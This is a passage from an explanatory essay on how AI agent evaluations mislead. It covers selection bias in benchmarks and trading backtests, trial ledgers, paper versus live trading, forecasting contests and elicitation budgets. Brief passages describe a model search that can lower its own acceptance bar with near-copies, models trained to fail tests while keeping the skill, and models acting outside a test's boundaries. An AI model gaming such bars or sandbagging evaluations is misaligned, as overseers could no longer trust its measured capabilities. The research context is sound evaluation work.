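For example, every configuration might always solve 45 of the 89 tasks, never solve 27, and have an even chance on each of the other 17. The average pass rate is still 60%, but only those 17 tasks can produce differences between configurations. The standard error is then √(17 × 0.25) / 89, or 2.3 points, so the best of 20 gains 4.4 points instead of 9.9. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8.

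A tester can estimate the gain from the results without knowing ρ:

1. Make a table with one row per task and one column per configuration, and enter 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
2. Shift each column by a constant so that all the columns have the same average.
3. Draw 89 rows at random with replacement. Keep each row whole, so that every configuration gets the same tasks.
4. Record how far the highest column average is above the common average.
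5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times and take the mean.

Subtracting this mean from the winner's pass rate gives a deflated score. The procedure resembles the Reality Check, which the economist Halbert White introduced in 2000. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reality Check as a bootstrap (repeated resampling) that accounts for every strategy examined. If the developer ran each task several times, step 3 should also resample the runs.

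Step 2 treats all the configurations as equally good, so the correction is too large when one of them is clearly better than the rest. A configuration with a true lead of 20 points, for example, would win almost every time, and luck would have little to do with its selection. The tester can instead skip step 2, choose a winner on the drawn tasks each time, and score it on the tasks that were not drawn (about 37% of them). The average drop from the winner's score on the drawn tasks to its score on the others is a rough estimate of the bias.

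### Selection in published AI results

Public leaderboards can reward developers for submitting many models. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had privately tested many variants there and could choose which scores to publish. Meta had tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators replied that it is not unfair to one developer if another chooses to submit more tests, but the best of 27 scores still reflects some luck. Choosing the best variant is ordinary product development, and the selection bias disappears if the published score uses only votes cast after the choice.

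Software that improves harnesses automatically can make the same kind of selection much faster. Meta-Harness, for example, rewrites a harness repeatedly. Zheng and colleagues started it from a harness called GenericAgent and compared the rewritten harness with the original on their 350 coding tasks. With the model GLM 5.1, the pass rate rose from 62.9% to 65.7%.

This gain of 2.8 points is slightly less than the 3.1 points that the best of five equally good, independent versions would gain by luck on 350 tasks. The gain from luck would be smaller if the versions' errors were correlated. If the method used the same tasks to choose a version and to score it, part of the 2.8 points could still be selection bias. If it chose the version on other tasks, only ordinary measurement error remains.

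Benchmark designers face a similar problem when they choose tasks. Zheng and colleagues also selected 80 of the 350 tasks as a cheaper version of their benchmark. The average pass rate over 21 combinations of harness and model was 66.07% on the short version and 66.10% on the full one. A close match was expected, because they had used those same 21 results to select the tasks. So they also tested the short version on six combinations they had not used in the selection.

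### Keeping a ledger of trials

All these corrections depend on a complete count of the attempts. Harvey and Liu had to assume a number, because nobody knows how many strategies investors have tried and discarded. An automated search can record every attempt in a trial ledger.

Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built such a ledger into a system in which a language model designs trading strategies. The model combines approved components through a fixed set of tools and cannot write its own code. Every complete strategy goes through the same backtest function, which adds it to the ledger, so the researcher cannot leave out failures by accident.

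In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for US stocks, and the ledger reached 102 trials. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021, compared with 1.15 for buying and holding. For 102 trials, the bar was 1.21, and the DSR was 0.86, below the required 0.95. On data from 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, and it returned 4.7%, while buying and holding returned 40.8%. PBO was only 0.01 because the strategy still ranked above most of the other candidates, many of which lost money.

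Deflation can also be too strict. Buying and holding had a DSR of 0.99 as a single hypothesis, but 0.45 when Gencay corrected it for the same 102 trials, although nobody had searched for that strategy. In another experiment, five separate searches of 18 trials each found the same kind of strategy. All five winners made money in the later period, with ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but their DSRs were only 0.15 to 0.29. Deflation may have rejected a strategy with some real value, although the five results are not independent confirmations because they share one price history.

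In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) combined a ledger with a sealed test period. They used language models to read news about S&P 500 companies and predict how the shares would move. They developed the method on data up to the end of 2025, then recorded a cryptographic hash of the plan and code, which would reveal any later change. They unlocked the results for January to July 2026 only after recording the hash.

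Their main model had looked reliable in validation. The daily rank correlation between its predictions and the shares' moves averaged 0.055 in one quarter and 0.065 in the next, but only 0.020 in the sealed period.

The ledger held 545 trials when they evaluated the trading strategies. It included every choice of filter, model and baseline as well as the strategies themselves. Since most entries were not Sharpe ratios, the researchers could not calculate V from them and used the theoretical variance of a Sharpe ratio instead:

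V = (1 + SR²/2) / (T − 1).

With 139 days of returns, √V is about 0.085. K(545) is 3.08, so the bar is 0.26 per day, or a little over 4 per year. The best strategy had an annual ratio of 1.88 before costs, or about 0.12 per day. After costs, the highest DSR was 0.024.

This bar is probably too high. Trials on 2025 data can lead a researcher to choose a bad strategy, but they cannot inflate its score on sealed data from 2026. Only choices among results from the sealed period can do that, and there were far fewer of those. The strategies would still have failed with a lower bar. Nearly all the main ones lost money after costs of 10 basis points. The exception had an annual ratio of 1.50, but it traded on only a few days. Even against a bar of zero, its DSR would have been about 0.87, assuming normally distributed returns.

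The full ledger was more useful after the researchers opened the sealed data and began looking for conditions under which the predictions might work better. Of 75 combinations of model and condition, eight passed a strict rule on the two validation quarters, where trading on them would have produced Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8. In the sealed period, five of the eight signals reversed direction and every strategy lost money after costs. This search brought the ledger to 1,620 trials, which raises the threshold to about 0.29 per day.

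### How a search can lower its own bar

Researchers usually calculate the bar after a search has finished. In a follow-up to the ledger study, *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) updated the bar after every trial and let the search accept only strategies that cleared its current value. This creates a loophole, because the bar depends on the spread of the scores as well as their number.

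Suppose 30 trials have Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of 0.5. K(30) is 2.07, so the bar is 1.04. The search then adds 30 strategies whose ratios all equal the current average. K rises to 2.35, but the standard deviation falls to 0.35 and the bar drops to 0.82. A strategy with a ratio of 0.9 now passes, although there is no new evidence about it.

More generally, one extra trial at the average reduces the standard deviation by a fraction of about 1/(2N) and raises K by about 1/(2N × ln N). The relative change in the bar is therefore

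−(1 / 2N) × (1 − 1 / ln N),

which is negative whenever N is 3 or more.

Gençay proposes two defenses. A variance floor stops V from falling below a preset value, and a high-water mark stops the bar from falling. To test them, Gençay inserted 30 mediocre near-copies into 12 recorded searches. The median change in the bar was −0.18 with no defense and −0.05 with the variance floor. With the high-water mark, the bar never fell.

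There is little evidence so far that language models exploit the loophole on their own. When GPT-4.1 could see an unprotected bar, 69% of its candidates were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it saw only the raw results and 64% with the high-water mark. Each figure is the median of three searches, so the differences could be due to chance.

With the moving bar, 36 of 37 searches ended without an accepted strategy, while all 16 searches without it put one forward. On later data, the 95% interval for every selected strategy's Sharpe ratio included zero. But a typical interval extended about 0.9 in each direction, so the test may have missed some useful strategies. The experiment also included no strategy known to be good, so it could not measure how often the bar rejects good strategies.

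The searches produced so many near-copies that about 100 trials amounted to only six to eight independent series of returns by one measure, and 10 to 32 by another. The bar was 0.19 to 0.36 higher with the full count than when estimated from this effective number. Gençay still used the full count during the search, because near-copies would lower both the effective number and the spread, widening the loophole. The effective number is safer as a check after the search.

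A live bar can also save money. One version of the search stopped once the bar had matched or exceeded the best result for three trials in a row. It ended after 8 or 9 trials and cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80. Its strategies did about as well on later data as those from the full searches.

### A fresh test instead of a correction

The simplest remedy for selection bias is to test the winner on data that was not used to choose it. A developer with 960 tasks could compare 20 configurations on 480 of them and run only the winner on the other 480. The second score has a standard error of about 2.2 points but no selection bias, and the developer does not need to know how many configurations were tried or how strongly their scores were correlated.

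Holding back tasks for a final test leaves fewer for choosing a configuration, so the developer is more likely to miss the best one. Harvey and Liu describe the same trade-off in finance. If half the data is held back, the first stage may discard good strategies through bad luck, but if only a tenth is held back, the second stage has too little data to tell good strategies from bad ones. Deflation uses all the data for both choosing and testing, but its result depends on the trial count and on assumptions about the errors.

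A held-out test also loses its value if people keep using it. If the developer runs five equally good finalists on the second 480 tasks and reports the best score, luck can again add up to 2.7 points. A researcher who revises a strategy after it fails and then retests it on the same data makes the same mistake, and outsiders may never find out. Harvey and Liu add that no historical data is entirely unseen, because the researcher already knows what happened in the economy. They suggest keeping only strategies that pass both a held-out test and a test on the full data that corrects for multiple testing.

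Fresh data is easier to obtain for agents than for most trading strategies, because a benchmark designer can write another hundred tasks in a few weeks, while an investor has to wait for the market. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of new data to reach the usual level of statistical significance. In one nine-year test, a well-documented trend-following strategy returned 55%, but its 95% interval included zero. Random weights returned 23% over the same period, so a profit on held-out data is weak evidence by itself. For coding agents, Gencay suggests using a separate set of hidden tests and judging the result against the number of candidate solutions the agent scored on the visible tests.

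Neither method detects look-ahead bias. Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the selection period and a DSR of 1.00. Its Sharpe ratio rose to 51.5 on the held-out data, because the future information was available there too.

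## Simulated results compared with live results

A live test can expose look-ahead bias that held-out data misses, because the agent cannot see prices that do not exist yet. Live tests in finance use either paper trading or real money. In paper trading, the agent receives market prices as they arrive, but its money is imaginary and software simulates how its orders are filled. In real-money trading, its orders go to the market.

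*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes a paper-trading test in which an agent called STEWARD managed $100,000 for 102 trading days, from April to September 2026. Nobody intervened in its trades. The prices, timing and rejected orders were real, but its orders could not move the market. Calls to language models cost $455, or about 1.1% of the account per year at that rate.

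When a live result is worse than an earlier backtest, unrealistic execution is only one possible reason. The market may have changed, the model can no longer rely on its memory of past prices, and selection bias may have raised the earlier score. To find out how much execution contributed, a tester can rerun the backtest on the dates of the live test:

live − old backtest = (new backtest − old backtest) + (live − new backtest).

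The two backtests differ because of the change of dates, which can remove any advantage the agent gained from memorized outcomes or lucky selection. Any remaining difference between the new backtest and the live result comes from execution and any randomness in the agent's decisions.

### Separating the dates from the execution

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected the results needed for this calculation in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* They backtested 32 methods of trading cryptocurrencies on data from 2025. Of these, 24 were machine-learning models that predict returns from prices and volumes, and the rest used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), language models or agents. They then ran 14 of the better methods in paper accounts on the exchange OKX from 4 June to 21 September 2026, and backtested them again on the same dates. All the tests included the exchange's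 fees. The table shows the total returns of six methods and of holding Bitcoin.

| Method | Backtest, 2025 | Backtest, June–Sept 2026 | Paper trading, June–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATs (neural network) | +71.7% | −15.9% | −8.8% |
| TCN (neural network) | +62.9% | −35.2% | −33.2% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +41.9% | +34.0% | +27.5% |
| LSTM (neural network) | +32.9% | +24.1% | +34.1% |
| FinMem (agent with a memory) | −20.8% | −6.6% | +5.3% |
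| Qwen (language model) | −68.6% | +11.4% | +37.8% |
| Bitcoin, bought and held | −7.6% | +30.4% | +30.4% |

The return of GATs was 80.5 points lower in paper trading than in the 2025 backtest. The new dates lowered it by 87.6 points, and the move from backtest to paper trading raised it by 7.1. Anyone who compared only the first and last columns might have blamed execution for a loss that also appears in the second backtest. (The 2025 column covers a full year and the others less than four months, so the sizes of the returns are not directly comparable.)

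Paper trading returned more than the same-date backtest for 10 of the 14 methods, and 4.3 points more on average. This does not prove that the backtests were too pessimistic about execution. Without Qwen, the average difference falls to 2.6 points, and Qwen's large gain may be partly due to chance. Yu and colleagues averaged three backtests for each method that used a language model, but they had only one paper-trading history.

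Slow execution does not appear to explain the differences either. The average delay between decision and trade was 19 seconds for the machine-learning models and 523 seconds for the agents, but the correlation between a method's delay and the size of its gap was about 0.05. With 14 methods, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect of delay remains possible.

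### Four weeks with real money

From 24 August 2026, Yu and colleagues also traded four of the methods with real money. They chose the four with the best paper-trading results after adjusting for movements in Bitcoin's price. The table compares returns over the same four weeks.

| Method | Backtest | Paper trading | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +6.2% | +10.1% | +3.7% |
| LSTM | −2.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
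| XGBoost | −3.6% | +0.3% | −0.8% |
| TRA (neural network) | −9.2% | −10.8% | −14.7% |
| Average of the four | −2.2% | −0.2% | −3.0% |
| Bitcoin, bought and held | +11.6% | +11.6% | +11.6% |

Real-money trading returned 2.8 points less on average than paper trading, but only 0.8 points less than the backtest. Four methods tested over four weeks provide too little data to establish either difference. More than half of the difference between paper and real-money returns came from Qwen alone, and if its two accounts called the model separately, they may have made different trades. Yu and colleagues suggest that worse prices also contributed, because they found that the gap between intended and actual prices grew nearly sixfold. But their text reports this gap in percent and their table reports it in parts per thousand, so the increase is uncertain.

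Some studies call paper trading "live". *AlphaCrafter* (2026) reports that an LSTM did well in backtests on US and Chinese stocks but much worse in "live trading", whereas agents built for quantitative trading were more consistent. The developers of one of those agents ran the comparison. The live phase used a brokerage's paper account and covered later dates than the backtest, so the LSTM's decline does not show the cost of real execution.

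### Alpha and beta

Qwen made money in those four weeks, but an investor who simply held Bitcoin made three times as much. To separate an agent's skill from the market's movement, investors fit

r − r_f = α + β × (r_m − r_f) + error,

where r is the agent's return, r_m is the market's and r_f is the return on a risk-free asset. Beta (β) measures how strongly the account moves with the market. Alpha (α) is the average return that this exposure does not explain. Suppose the market returns 12% in a year and government bills return 4%. An account with a beta of 0.5 should return 4% + 0.5 × 8%, or 8%. If it returns 9%, its alpha is one percentage point.

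Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, applied this method to 91 backtests of six language models. The backtests removed several common sources of inflated results, though they were not live tests. Agents saw each headline only after the minute it was published, and their orders filled at the next day's open. Each trade cost 5 basis points plus a tenth of the overnight price change and a square-root charge for price impact. No order could exceed 1% of a stock's average daily volume.

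The models chose among 56 large US stocks once every five trading days. Each could hold up to ten stocks and keep the rest of its $100,000 in cash. They traded during the market rally from 2 January to 11 November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The table gives average results from runs with company names and dates hidden. Alpha is in percent per year, after adjusting for the market, company size, growth stocks and recent winners. SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

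| Model | Return, 2026 | Beta | Alpha | Return, 2022 | Beta | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | 0.59 | +1.8 | +0.4% | 0.55 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | 0.35 | +3.5 | −3.7% | 0.29 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | 0.70 | −1.6 | −8.4% | 0.46 | −8.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | 0.19 | −8.7 | −1.6% | 0.25 | +2.7 |
| SPY | +12.1% | 1 | 0 | −18.6% | 1 | 0 |

All six models lost less than SPY in 2022, mainly because they held an average of only 44% of their money in stocks. None beat SPY in 2026. A leaderboard of returns would therefore have ranked cautious agents higher in 2022 and fully invested ones higher in 2026.

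None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. A significant result was unlikely in any single run, because the typical standard error was 7.2% per year and an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14%. The average alpha over all runs, which is stronger evidence, was −2.3% per year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

Wang also replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. The agents' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 would mean no skill. Luck also made the models hard to rank, because two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

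The agents were better at following rules. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain or risky markets, the share it held in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 percentage points. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, and the agents had only public prices and news about very large companies. An agent with private data or a proven trading signal might do better.

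### A contest with 3,505 funded accounts

The largest of these tests with real money lasted only three weeks, from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe it in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. It was a contest run by their own company, in which users deposited the cryptocurrency ether in 3,505 accounts. In each account, an agent based on the same Qwen model traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies named after jokes.

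Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account kept about half its value. Together, users withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so larger accounts probably did better than small ones. Each trade cost 2.3%. An account that moved all its money into a coin and back out 15 times would keep about 50% of its value (0.977³⁰) even if no price changed.

The contest had no matching run with lower fees, so its results cannot separate the effect of bad decisions from that of high costs. It was also harsher than an ordinary market, because the organizers regularly eliminated the weakest coin. The results might therefore understate what the same agents could earn elsewhere.

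For Barton and colleagues' second group of agents, the simulator was instead more favorable than the real exchange. From June 2026, users created more than 500 agents that bet on price movements, mostly with simulated money. The simulator charged no slippage and no funding costs (the regular payments that holders of such bets make to one another), and it let losing positions stay open about twice as long as the real exchange would. Even with these favorable assumptions, the agents had lost $217,000 by 26 July with a fee of 5.5 basis points per trade, and would have lost $148,000 without any fee.

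Small differences in timing also had large effects. In one pair of otherwise identical agents, shifting the schedule by 15 minutes turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21.

### What trading studies disclose

Readers can judge how far a backtest might be from live trading only if they know how it handled timing, fills and costs. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, checked 18 studies for this information. Questions about timing and costs applied to 14 of them:

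| Information | Fully documented | Partly documented | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| When information arrived and orders filled | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Trading costs | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A study counted as fully documented only if it stated the commission and at least one other cost in all its relevant experiments. Xu and colleagues chose the studies by hand to cover different designs, so the counts do not estimate rates for the whole field. Missing information does not prove a result wrong, but the omitted costs can be large. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of the agent system TradingAgents in which costs lowered the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.

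The survey of 80 studies by Xia and colleagues used a looser standard and found more disclosure. In that survey, 47 studies reported how orders took effect, 47 reported trading costs, and 50 described a split between earlier and later data. Only 1 of the 19 studies from a search that ended in March 2026 reported trading costs, compared with 46 of the 61 from a second search covering the next six months. This difference may not reflect a real improvement, because the two searches used different databases and Xia and colleagues checked the first group more thoroughly. The share of studies that reported how orders took effect was nearly the same in both groups, at 58% and 59%.

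A test that uses live data can still have unrealistic costs. Xu and colleagues point out that LiveTradeBench, a benchmark in which agents trade on incoming prices, leaves out fees and spreads. Another benchmark, DeepFund, leaves out transaction fees. Agents in both benchmarks cannot look up future prices, but they can still pay less to trade than they would in a real market.

### Forecasts of events that have not happened

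Forecasting contests isolate the effect of information timing from that of execution, because a forecast needs no buyer or seller and is scored exactly as submitted. If the event has not happened yet, the answer cannot be in the model's training data or on the web.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran such a contest from January to April 2026. In it, 173 AI systems, or bots, answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus selected the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, which avoids selection bias. It then compared the bots' combined forecasts with the professionals'.

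The next contest ran in the summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question in each season. Zero means both teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
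| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result was a statistical tie, with a p-value of 0.935. In spring, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a small lead for either team. At that level of variation, a margin of error of one point would require nearly 1,300 questions, but 99 questions would easily have been enough to detect a gap as large as the one in mid-2025.

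The tie applies to the best bots as a team. In summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete individually. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, people took the first two places in spring and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports that a bot led the summer Cup on 20 August and that bots held five of the top ten places. In September, AI systems took the top two places, which AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes as the first win for an AI. A Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck strongly affects the top rankings. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have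 likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July from a separate benchmark.

These results show that an agent can still perform well when it is tested on questions whose answers do not exist yet. They don't contradict the poor trading results, because a share price already reflects the forecasts of many traders. An agent can therefore predict as well as a professional and still earn no alpha. To make a profit, it has to be more accurate than the price by enough to cover its costs.

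### Office and laboratory work

Few benchmarks of office work can be compared directly with a live version of the same test. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI came close to such a comparison in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

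No model met the standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and overlook the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a test that used them as graders might have missed these weaknesses.

The 17-point gap shows that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ considerably in their usefulness to a particular employer. It does not measure how much execution assumptions inflate benchmark scores, because Epoch's tasks differed from the benchmarks in content and grading as well as in realism, and they all came from a single organization.

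In laboratory work, a model's advice can be correct and still fail to help, because a person has to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. A trial of this size could have missed a moderate benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, so it does not show how much help the much stronger models of late 2026 would give.

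## When testing without friction is justified

A developer deciding whether to release a model may need to know whether anyone could use it to break into a hospital's network. If the agent fails a test that stops after an hour, the developer has learned little about what an attacker could do by leaving it running for a week, so the developer needs a score that reflects the most the agent can do.

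Retries alone can make a low pass rate misleading. If an agent finds a working attack in 2% of attempts, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), provided they can tell when an attempt has worked.

Attackers can also improve the model. In its guidelines, METR (2024), a group that evaluates AI models, tells testers to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work on it. Someone who steals a model can retrain it, and the users of a popular product will try many prompts its developer never thought of. A developer could also have trained a model to fail the tasks in the test while keeping the underlying skill.

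METR treats a failure as spurious if a small fix would prevent it on almost any task. For example, a session may expire while the agent waits for a busy server halfway through an interactive task. METR advises testers to fix such a problem and run the task again, or to count the task as solved. If the agent misunderstands a difficult technical concept, the failure still counts. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and described its advice as reasoned guesses.

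Later rules and practice have the same aim. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, defines elicitation as enhancing a model so that testers can measure the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained". OpenAI (2026) says that some cybersecurity evaluations are run with a model's safeguards deliberately lowered for this reason. Lowering safeguards carries its own risks, and two of OpenAI's testing partners found that models had acted outside a test's intended boundaries.

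### How much a larger budget adds

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much ordinary limits lower scores. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The models could summarize their earlier work when they ran out of room for it, and could submit any number of answers. A task with a right-or-wrong answer counted as solved if any submission was correct. The table shows the average gain from the usual budget to the larger one. Where published budgets vary, the usual budget is the upper end of the range.

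| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

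The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The coding gains were small partly because the budgets were already large and less than doubled. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores hardly moved even though the budget grew about 600-fold.

The effect can be much larger in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which it succeeds 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the horizon of the best models on short cybersecurity tasks rises from about 2 hours to 14 when the token budget grows from 2.5 million to 50 million. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the field also seems to advance faster at the larger budget, where the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper.

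A large budget does not guarantee a true ceiling. If y(B) is the score at budget B, McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth as

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

in points per tenfold increase in tokens. A score that rises from 60% at 5 million tokens to 61.5% at 10 million has a g of 5. They treat a curve as flat when g is below 1. All six models were still above that level on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, so even these scores are lower bounds. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that performance eventually leveled off in every release period it examined. More tokens will therefore not always help, but a tester has to find the plateau before calling a score a ceiling.

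OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, treats the result of any one-time attempt to bring out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Server speed, repeatability and falling costs

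Researchers also remove friction to study how well a model reasons, regardless of how fast its provider's servers are. This justifies using a token clock instead of a wall clock, but it doesn't justify pausing the environment while the model thinks, because how much a model needs to think is part of how it reasons. Limits on time or tokens still affect the result, and Buchanan and colleagues call a fixed budget "an arbitrary operating point".

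Another reason to test without friction is reproducibility. If websites change and servers fail at random, two laboratories can get different scores for the same agent. But reproducibility only requires fixed conditions, and these can include failures. For example, a simulated website can fail on the third request in every run, so that every agent faces the same failure.

Reproducibility can even be a reason to add friction. AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens in its time-horizon tests, although it knew the limit lowered success rates. Without the limit, the models solved so many tasks that AISI could not calculate their time horizons. The limit makes models comparable, but the results understate what each could do.

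Testing without friction can also be justified because the friction may disappear. A token budget that only a government can afford this year may become affordable for a small company as token prices fall. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that best-case tests give early warning of abilities that may soon become widespread, so that institutions have time to prepare.

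Testing without friction can be justified as a forecast when better technology will reduce the friction. But faster models won't shorten a government office's approval process or bring back an email sent to the wrong person. Testers who use a ceiling score as a forecast should therefore state which friction they expect to disappear, and when.

### Could the person in the claim obtain that condition?

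Every claim about an agent involves a user, such as an attacker, an employer or a patient. A test may assume any condition that this user could really obtain. Assuming a condition the user could not obtain can inflate the score, even when the tester calls the score an upper bound.

An attacker can wait, so removing a time limit is reasonable in a test of what an attacker could do. But nobody can obtain tomorrow's share prices or a software fix that hasn't been written yet, so look-ahead bias is as unacceptable in a ceiling score as in an operating score. METR is generous about other obstacles but says that developers should not train models on solutions to the test's tasks. A memorized solution won't help an attacker with a new target.

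It is less obvious whether a test should tell the model if each submission was correct. McFadyen and colleagues ran their tests both ways. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A programmer with a good set of tests can give an agent such feedback, but a scientist with an unsolved problem usually can't. Even the 9.3-point gain depends on someone being able to pick out the correct submission. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer from the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

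Opponents matter too, because an attacker can't arrange for a defended target to have no defenders. Suppose each attempt in the earlier example still succeeds 2% of the time, but 5% of attempts alert a security team that ends the attack. The chance of ever succeeding is then at most

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05) = 29%,

however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. The 87% from the test without defenders is a fair estimate for an unprotected system, but far too high for this one. An agent that tried to avoid detection might do better than 29%.

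Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) specifies in its risk thresholds who might use a model and what resources they would have. One threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. Another concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. A test in which experts operate the model could suit the second threshold but would be too generous for the first. The laboratory trial with novices is more relevant there. A third threshold, for automated AI research, includes a cost limit. One way to meet it is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

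### Three claims about one agent

Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness, had its own virtual computer and the necessary accounts. In about 45 minutes, it wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

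People stepped in five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, such as a login check that software is not allowed to complete, or to a harness crash. The fifth was needed because the agent had forgotten where to find its login details.

Whether this run supports a claim depends on what the person in the claim could obtain:

| Condition | "It could publish an app" | "It can replace a contractor" | "It can act unsupervised" |
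|---|---|---|---|
| Someone completes login checks and restarts the harness | Yes | Yes, at a cost | No |
| Someone keeps the best of several attempts | Yes | Yes, if the client pays for all of them | No |
| The agent has unlimited time | Yes | Only until the client's deadline | Only until the job's deadline |
| The agent has a solution from the future | No | No | No |

The run is good evidence for the first claim, because a determined user could complete a login check and spend the roughly $1,000 that the run cost. But one success is weak evidence of reliability. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only success rates below 5%.

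For the second claim, the login checks count against the agent, because a human contractor would complete them without the client's help. Apple's ten-day review does not, since a contractor would have to wait as well. The client also cares about quality, and this app had a sound switch that did nothing and a store screenshot with formatting errors. If a client can recognize and reject bad work, then

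cost per acceptable app = (c + s) / p,

where c is the agent's cost per attempt, s is the cost of human help and checking, and p is the share of attempts the client would accept. With c at $1,000, s at $200 and p at 50%, each acceptable app costs $2,400.

Development accounted for only $25 of the actual $1,000. Almost all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied, and Kapoor and colleagues think that changes to the harness could cut the total to a tenth. The cost per acceptable app in the example would then fall to $600. The original cost therefore makes the agent look less competitive than it could easily be, but a test that ignored cost and quality would make it look too good. One run isn't enough to estimate p, so the second claim remains open.

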